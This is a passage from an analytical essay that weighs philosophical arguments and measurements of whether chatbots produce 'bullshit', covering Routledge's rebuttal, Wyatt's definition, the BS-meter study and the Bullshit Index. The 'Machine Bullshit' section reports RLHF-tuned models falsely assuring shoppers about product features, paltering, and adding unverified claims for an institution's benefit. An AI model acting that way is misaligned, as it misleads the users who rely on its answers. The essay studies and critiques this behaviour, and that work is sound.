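Sparrow and Flenady allow that a chatbot's answers can be evidence if it has a good record. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, is stricter. He imagines a friend who always claims to have slept less than he did. If the friend says three hours, we can infer that he slept longer, because his lies have a known relation to the truth. If he is bullshitting instead, we can infer nothing. Landes concludes that we should use chatbots only for things we can check ourselves, such as whether a piece of code runs. His advice is sensible where a chatbot's record is unknown, but the analogy is too strong, because ChatGPT's answers about capital cities are related to the truth through the people who wrote the training text.

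### Routledge's rebuttal

That indirect relation is central to the most direct attack on Hicks and his co-authors, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) by Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool. He argues that earlier critics, including Fisher, had not fully answered the original argument on its own terms.

Routledge begins with the implausible implications of the definition. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a summary for Times Higher Education, he notes that an actor rehearsing a script and a singer performing lyrics are indifferent to whether the words are true, but neither is bullshitting. They lack an ulterior motive that threatens respect for truth. He thinks Frankfurt's concept collapses without such a motive, and that chatbots don't have one.

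The actor is a good counterexample to soft bullshit as Hicks and his co-authors define it. It does not refute Fisher's definition, because nobody has asked the actor a factual question, or Blackwell's 2025 version, in which the motive is the seller's. Routledge acknowledges that owners can influence a chatbot politically, and gives Grok as the extreme case, but replies that bias need not involve indifference to truth. He is right about Grok, but his reply is less persuasive for a company that wants its chatbot to please everyone.

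Routledge's second argument concerns what a language model is for. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. He concludes that calling the model indifferent to truth is misleading, although how well it tracks truth depends on its training data and fine-tuning.

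The compass is a better comparison than the rock, but a navigator can correct for a compass's error because the angle between magnetic and geographic north is known for each place. A chatbot's user has no comparable chart showing where the most probable answer differs from the true one, and can't tell from the way an answer looks whether it is wrong, like Sydney, or right, like Canberra.

Routledge also draws on philosophical theories of function, including Larry Wright's from 1973, which holds roughly that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but it is there because it pumps. If companies keep and sell chatbots partly because they give correct answers, then giving correct answers is one of their functions, even though they do it by predicting words. Hicks and his co-authors also base their argument on selection,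 but they assume that developers selected ChatGPT for seeming human. Both sides therefore need evidence about what developers select for. The tests that Kalai and his co-authors described give each side some support, since they reward both correct answers and confident guesses.

Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the paper's terminology might dissuade students from using the technology. In the last part of the rebuttal, Routledge says he thinks the terminology does harm by encouraging universities to ban AI or design assessments around it, when they should be teaching students to question its output. He cites a survey in which 88 percent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment in 2025, up from 53 percent in 2024. He prefers narrower words, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanation.

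The survey suggests that calling ChatGPT bullshit has not deterred many students, but it can't show that the word made anything worse. The word could also be accurate even if it is a poor teaching aid. This part of the argument matters less to Blackwell's use of the term because his complaint was about education itself, not students using chatbots.

The charge that chatbots bullshit has also appeared in business research. *AI as artificial ignorance* (Flyvbjerg, 2025), a three-page article in a project-management journal, reports some simple tests of AI and concludes that AI puts rhetoric ahead of truth and lacks a concept of truth.

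### Judging the text

In 2025, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan proposed shifting the debate from the speaker to the chatbot's output. In their view, bullshit is output with flaws such as falsity, exaggeration or pseudo-profundity. Wyatt tried to turn this proposal into a definition in *Output first*, a talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference in July 2026.

Two cases show the appeal of Wyatt's view. In the first, ChatGPT supplies a list of five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the second, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reviews a philosopher's draft and finds real flaws that he had missed. The view held by Hicks and his co-authors implies that both outputs are bullshit. Wyatt thinks only the first is, and most users would probably agree.

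Wyatt builds on the philosopher Florian Cova, who compared bullshit to hot air. In Cova's example, a waiter in Nice describes a dish to a tourist as the "Prince of the Seas" in a sauce of Provençal fruits, and it turns out to be sardines in oil. The description sounds much more interesting than it is, but it does track the contents of the dish, so the problem isn't indifference to truth. In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does nothing to further the inquiry's aims. He counts a system as bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not.

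On this account, the same chatbot can bullshit in one setting and not in another. Wyatt imagines asking two models when Sally Hemings was born. A model trained only on recent medical articles and made to answer every question will produce bullshit, while one trained on early American history and made to answer only when it has the information will not.

The definition has a serious drawback because it erases the difference between bullshit and an honest mistake. A witness who tries carefully to recall a number plate but gets it wrong does nothing to further the investigation, so her statement would be bullshit. Frankfurt developed his concept largely to separate such people from those who don't care whether what they say is true. The definition would also exclude made-up answers that happen to be right. If a chatbot made up an answer about Australia's capital, "Sydney" would be bullshit but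 "Canberra" would not. The term "hallucination" has much the same problem.

This definition suits Blackwell's argument about work surprisingly well, though. A pointless report doesn't further anyone's inquiry, even if its author cared about accuracy. Wyatt's examples of activities that tend to produce bullshit include writing a compulsory but insincere diversity statement for a job application. This connects Frankfurt's subject, speech, with Graeber's subject, pointless work, more clearly than Blackwell did, but only by abandoning Frankfurt's definition.

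### Process, speaker or text

Wyatt calls Frankfurt's account "process-based" because it concerns the act of bullshitting. For chatbots, it helps to separate the speaker's attitudes from the mechanism that produces the words, because a developer can change the mechanism without giving the program a mind.

| Where the bullshit is | Who puts it there | Can a correct answer be bullshit? | What would end it |
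|---|---|---|---|
| In the process | Blackwell in 2023; Fisher; *The Polite Liar*; in effect, Hicks, Humphries and Slater on soft bullshit | Yes, if truth played no part in producing it | A check, or training that rewards accuracy |
| In the speaker | Frankfurt; Hicks, Humphries and Slater on hard bullshit; *Machine Bullshit*; Landes; Sparrow and Flenady; Flyvbjerg; Blackwell in 2025, with the seller as speaker; Routledge, who finds no suitable motive and so no bullshit | Yes, if the speaker doesn't care | A speaker who cares about truth |
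| In the text | Cohen; Gunkel and Coghlan; Wyatt; the BS-meter of Blackwell and his co-authors | Only if it is empty or useless | Better answers |

Blackwell appears in every row. He can hold all three positions at once, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a text could score well on the BS-meter without having been checked at all, and nobody might need a report even if it had been carefully checked.

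## Measurements of bullshit and what they mean for trust and deployment, 2024 to 2026

In the BS-meter paper, Blackwell, Alessandro Trevisan, Harry Giddens and Sarah Dillon tried to measure bullshit. They posted the paper in November 2024 and revised it in June 2025. They wanted to know whether the prose that ChatGPT produces when it has nothing to report was already common in human writing, particularly in politics and in what Graeber called bullshit jobs.

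### How the BS-meter works

Trevisan and colleagues collected 1,000 articles from Nature as examples of precise, factual writing. They then gave ChatGPT-4o Nature's instructions to authors and asked it to write articles with the same titles. ChatGPT had done no experiments, so it made up tables of observations and added long, vague passages that reminded the researchers of weak students' work. Frankfurt had described the same situation, in which someone has to talk without knowing what he is talking about.

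Next they trained two programs to tell the real articles from the invented ones. The first looks at which words are unusually frequent in a text, and the second, a small language model called RoBERTa, looks at the contexts in which words appear. Both sorted the articles without a single error. Each program also reports how confident it is, and the researchers turned that confidence into a score from -5 (like Nature) to 5 (like ChatGPT). They averaged the two scores and stretched the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

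BS-meter = 10 × (average score + 5)

A text that resembles both sets equally therefore gets 50. The score depends on the logarithm of the program's remaining uncertainty, so going from 90 to 99 percent confidence moves it as far as going from 99 to 99.9 percent. A high score means very high confidence that a text belongs with ChatGPT's articles, not that the text contains a lot of bullshit.

A more basic problem is that ChatGPT wrote all the bullshit in the training texts and nothing else in them, so the programs could have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style instead of bullshit. The researchers found one such shortcut when an early version identified Nature articles by the word "figure", which they then removed. A good test would be to give ChatGPT the full text of real Nature articles and ask for accurate summaries. If those also scored close to 100, the meter would be detecting ChatGPT's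 style.

The two programs also agree weakly on new texts, with a correlation of 0.282. Trevisan and his co-authors take this to mean that the programs pick up different features of language, which is a reason to combine them. But if both measured bullshit, one would expect them to agree more closely.

### Manifestos and everyday speech

Trevisan and colleagues conclude that "ordinary people speak like scientists, while politicians talk like ChatGPT". In their first experiment, 45 British party manifestos from 1945 to 2005 had an average score of 49.36, and 45 transcripts of everyday speech averaged 9.40.

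The second half of that sentence is overstated. A score of 49.36 is almost exactly at the midpoint, slightly on Nature's side. The manifestos resemble ChatGPT's articles far more than everyday speech does, but on average they resemble Nature's just as much. The first half is doubtful too, because the programs have no category for "neither". A chat between neighbours isn't much like a Nature article, and it may score at Nature's end of the scale simply because it lacks words typical of ChatGPT.

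The researchers argue that the meter doesn't just detect formal language. They point out that scientists and politicians both write formally, so formality should have put the manifestos near Nature and the conversations near ChatGPT. This is a fair argument, but the manifestos and conversations also differ in genre. A manifesto sets out aims in general terms, which could produce vague prose whether or not the writers cared about the truth. Comparing manifestos with other written plans, such as a charity's strategy, would be a better test.

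### Texts from bullshit jobs

For the second experiment the researchers picked 100 texts from the internet, ten for each of Graeber's five types of bullshit job and ten to contrast with each type. The flunkies' texts, for example, were corporate biographies of chief executives, on the assumption that an underling had drafted them, and the contrast was historical biographies of engineers. Overall, the "bullshit" texts averaged 52.47 and the contrast texts 28.87. The paper gives these figures for the five types:

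| Type of job | "Bullshit" texts | Contrast texts | Gap | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flunkies | 54.96 | 13.28 | 41.68 | p far below 0.001 |
| Goons | 62.43 | 40.22 | 22.21 | p < 0.05 |
| Duct tapers | 42.50 | 31.08 | 11.42 | p = 0.23 |
| Box tickers | 24.38 | 20.71 | 3.67 | p < 0.05 |
| Taskmasters | 47.16 | 25.14 | 22.02 | p < 0.05 |

These figures are inconsistent. The groups are the same size, so the overall averages should equal the column averages of about 46.3 and 26.1. The error is probably in the box-ticker row, where the paper calls a gap of 3.67 significant but calls the duct tapers' larger gap of 11.42 insignificant. Box-ticker averages of about 55.3 and 34.6 would produce the reported overall averages. The overall result holds either way, since the other four types alone average 51.8 against 27.4.

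The choice of texts is a bigger worry. The contrast texts for taskmasters were job descriptions for work such as laundry and road maintenance. Trevisan and colleagues treat these as the language of people with useful jobs, but a personnel office probably wrote them, and Graeber might well have classed that writing as box ticking. The contrast texts for goons came from whistleblowers, public health educators and human rights groups, chosen because they report the truth against opposition. These texts scored 40.22, hardly less than the duct tapers' refund policies and business apologies. A measure of indifference to truth should have separated those two groups easily.

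ChatGPT may also have written some of the "bullshit" texts. The box tickers had won compliance awards in 2023 and 2024, and the taskmasters were on a 2024 list of leadership gurus, so their publicists could have used ChatGPT. The researchers knew of no such case in their "bullshit" sample, but an AI detector gave an 84 percent probability that one of their contrast texts, on building a wall, was machine-written. The manifestos don't have this problem because they all predate ChatGPT.

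The meter is probably detecting something real. A team of students replicated the results with their own classifier, which makes a programming error unlikely. I suspect the meter responds to promotional vagueness, which chief executives' biographies have and engineers' mostly lack. That would still help Blackwell's argument about work, since it would suggest that ChatGPT already writes much like a corporate publicist. But promotional vagueness is weak evidence that either ChatGPT or the publicist is indifferent to truth. The paper concedes that the meter detects "some patterns of language use", without establishing what they reflect, but ends by calling the results compelling evidence of bullshit.

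### The chatbot layer as cause or cure

By the time of the BS-meter paper, Blackwell had shifted the blame from ChatGPT's output itself to the chatbot layer of current products. Developers would have to make most fixes in that same layer.

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher recommends guardrails as the cure. Trevisan and colleagues count guardrails among the components of the layer they blame, and remark that companies use the word when they want to stress safety. The two positions are compatible, because Fisher describes what a developer could add to a model, while Trevisan and colleagues describe what they think developers have added so far.

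They never ran the BS-meter on a pretrained model without the chatbot layer, so it can't settle whether they are right about current products. Given the title of a Nature article, such a model would probably also continue with invented science, since articles usually follow titles. The layer could at least have made ChatGPT reply that it had no data. So the layer may explain the style of ChatGPT's articles, but it probably isn't why ChatGPT could make up the findings.

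### An index of indifference

*Machine Bullshit*, a paper of July 2025 by six researchers at Princeton and Berkeley, comes closer to a test because it compares models before and after RLHF. Its Bullshit Index uses two numbers for each statement. One is the model's "internal belief", *p*, which the researchers get by asking a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability that the model gives to the answer "true". The other, *y*, is 1 if the model asserts the statement when talking to a user and 0 if it denies it. The index is

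BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. Four statements with invented numbers show how it works:

| Statement | Belief *p* | Honest speaker | Liar | Bullshitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | asserts | denies | asserts |
| B | 0.8 | asserts | denies | denies |
| C | 0.2 | denies | asserts | denies |
| D | 0.1 | denies | asserts | asserts |
| Correlation *r* | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
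| Bullshit Index | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Liars and honest speakers get the same low score on the index because their beliefs determine what they say, which is consistent with Frankfurt's account. A speaker who sincerely reports mistaken beliefs also scores low, so the index, unlike a test of accuracy, separates bullshit from honest error.

The main experiment simulated an online shop. The assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only prices and asked about one feature. Sometimes the cheapest product had that feature, sometimes it didn't, and sometimes the table didn't show whether it did. The researchers compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions of each tuned by RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction.

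After RLHF, Llama-3-8b falsely assured users that the product had the feature in 67.9 percent of the cases where it didn't, up from 11.8 percent. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, the model gave unfounded assurances in 84.5 percent of cases, up from 20.9 percent. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The models' multiple-choice answers didn't worsen to the same degree, so the researchers conclude that RLHF made the models less committed to reporting the truth without making them much more confused about it.

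In one example, the customer wanted an OLED television, but the table didn't specify the panel type of two of the three televisions. Before the tuning, Llama-2-7b replied that the information was missing. Afterwards, it wrote that these two could potentially offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

*Machine Bullshit* also reports a rise in "paltering", meaning true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Fact-checking each sentence separately would not catch it. After the tuning, paltering's estimated harm to shoppers nearly doubled, and it did them more harm than the other three kinds of bullshit in the study.

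These results partly support Blackwell's later position, because they show that reward training, one part of the chatbot layer, can make a model much less truthful. But the model in the "before" condition already greeted customers and offered to help, so the experiment compared two chatbots rather than a pretrained model and a chatbot. The reward was also unusually crude. Raters who scored the assistant after the television arrived would presumably have penalized the same answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reduced some kinds of falsehood. The claim in *The Polite Liar* that truth has no influence on the reward is therefore too strong as a description of RLHF in general.

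A second experiment is in some ways better evidence, because it changed only the instructions. The researchers told commercial models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by 26.1 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies write such instructions as part of the chatbot layer, which fits Blackwell's 2025 argument that the seller is the one indifferent to truth. However, a language model scored the answers in this experiment, and human raters agreed very little with one another about which answers contained bullshit, although the model's scores usually matched the majority's.

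The index is harder to reconcile with Blackwell's original argument. If language models could not tell true from false at all, they would have no internal belief to compare with their claims, and the index would be meaningless. "Belief" is a generous name for the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the relevant facts were in the assistant's instructions, so the experiment does not show what a model knows about the wider world. Even so, the tuned models had access to the correct answer and often asserted something else, which makes them seem more like Frankfurt's bullshitter than like a program that cannot tell true from false.

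### Checking in the systems of 2026

Blackwell wrote in *Oops! We Automated Bullshit* that there is "no algorithm in ChatGPT to check which parts are true". Kalai and colleagues' mathematics predicts errors even when the training text is flawless, but this result concerns pretrained models and doesn't show that the problem is permanent. They point out that a program that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, and that the tests that now reward guessing could be scored differently. If a right answer earned a point and a wrong answer lost one, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right would lose 0.4 points on average by guessing, so it would do better to abstain. They want the main tests to change this way, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

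Tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026 found large differences in how often models guess when they don't know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

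These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the other ten gives about six false answers. A model that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the other 60 gives only two or three, but it leaves more than 57 questions unanswered. A program that never answered would have a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of correct answers.

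If Argon also answers a reasonable share of questions, its low rate is hard to reconcile with indifference to truth by design. A system can abstain at the right moments only if its likelihood of being right affects whether it makes a statement, though this need not involve a separate checking procedure. Astra's rate suggests that this effect is much weaker in Astra.

Users also need to know how confident a model is in the answers it does give. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that is 70 percent confident about each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly accurate, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, the user can't tell that 15 of them are likely to be wrong. Making a model reason before it answers can increase bullshit. In *Machine Bullshit*, prompting GPT-4o-mini to do so raised empty rhetoric by 20.9 percentage points and paltering by 11.5.

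Mathematics is the clearest exception to Blackwell's sentence. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument, so an algorithm did check which parts were true. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, and Lean can't check someone's birthday or the panel type of a television. For most everyday questions, how much an answer is checked, if at all, depends on the product.

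### Sorting tasks by stakes and ease of checking

Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024), in *Beware of Botshit*, start from the person using the chatbot. They define "botshit" as made-up chatbot content that a person uses uncritically for a task. This is narrower than Frankfurt's concept, because it covers only untrue or unfounded content, and it puts the failure with the user, whereas Blackwell blames the product and its seller. They suggest asking how much the truth of an answer matters for the task and how easily someone can check it. The two questions give four ways of working:

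| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth matters a lot** | *Automated*: pre-approving loans. The main risk is that the human checker stops paying attention. | *Authenticated*: investing in an unfamiliar industry. The main risk is trusting the chatbot too much or too little. |
| **Truth matters little** | *Autonomous*: routine customer questions. The main risk is that users don't understand how the system works. | *Augmented*: brainstorming. The main risk is overlooking useful or harmful suggestions. |

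Landes would use chatbots only for things we can check ourselves, which would rule out both uses in the right-hand column. Hannigan and colleagues allow both, provided people treat the output as raw material or test it against their own judgement.

In the loan example, a chatbot might summarise an application and report that the applicant earns £42,000 a year and has never missed a payment. A mistake could be expensive, but a banker can check both claims against a payslip and a credit record in a few minutes, so the bank can let the chatbot prepare the file and have the banker approve it. But after 200 correct summaries, the banker may approve the next one without reading it. A more accurate chatbot makes this more likely because errors are rarer. Hannigan and his co-authors recommend that staff regularly do some of the work by hand to stay alert. The bank could also add a few files with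 deliberate errors and count how many the banker catches.

Hannigan and his co-authors list routine customer questions as work that a chatbot can do on its own, because little depends on the answer and it is easy to check. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a television has an OLED screen, that may be true for the shop, which loses at most one sale and has the product table. But the customer may spend a thousand pounds on the wrong television, and in the experiment she could see only the price. The shop and the customer could therefore classify the same question differently, and the company that deploys the chatbot usually makes that decision. An inexpensive remedy in this case would be a program that compares every feature the chatbot mentions with the product table, and replaces any claim the table doesn't support with a statement that the shop doesn't know.
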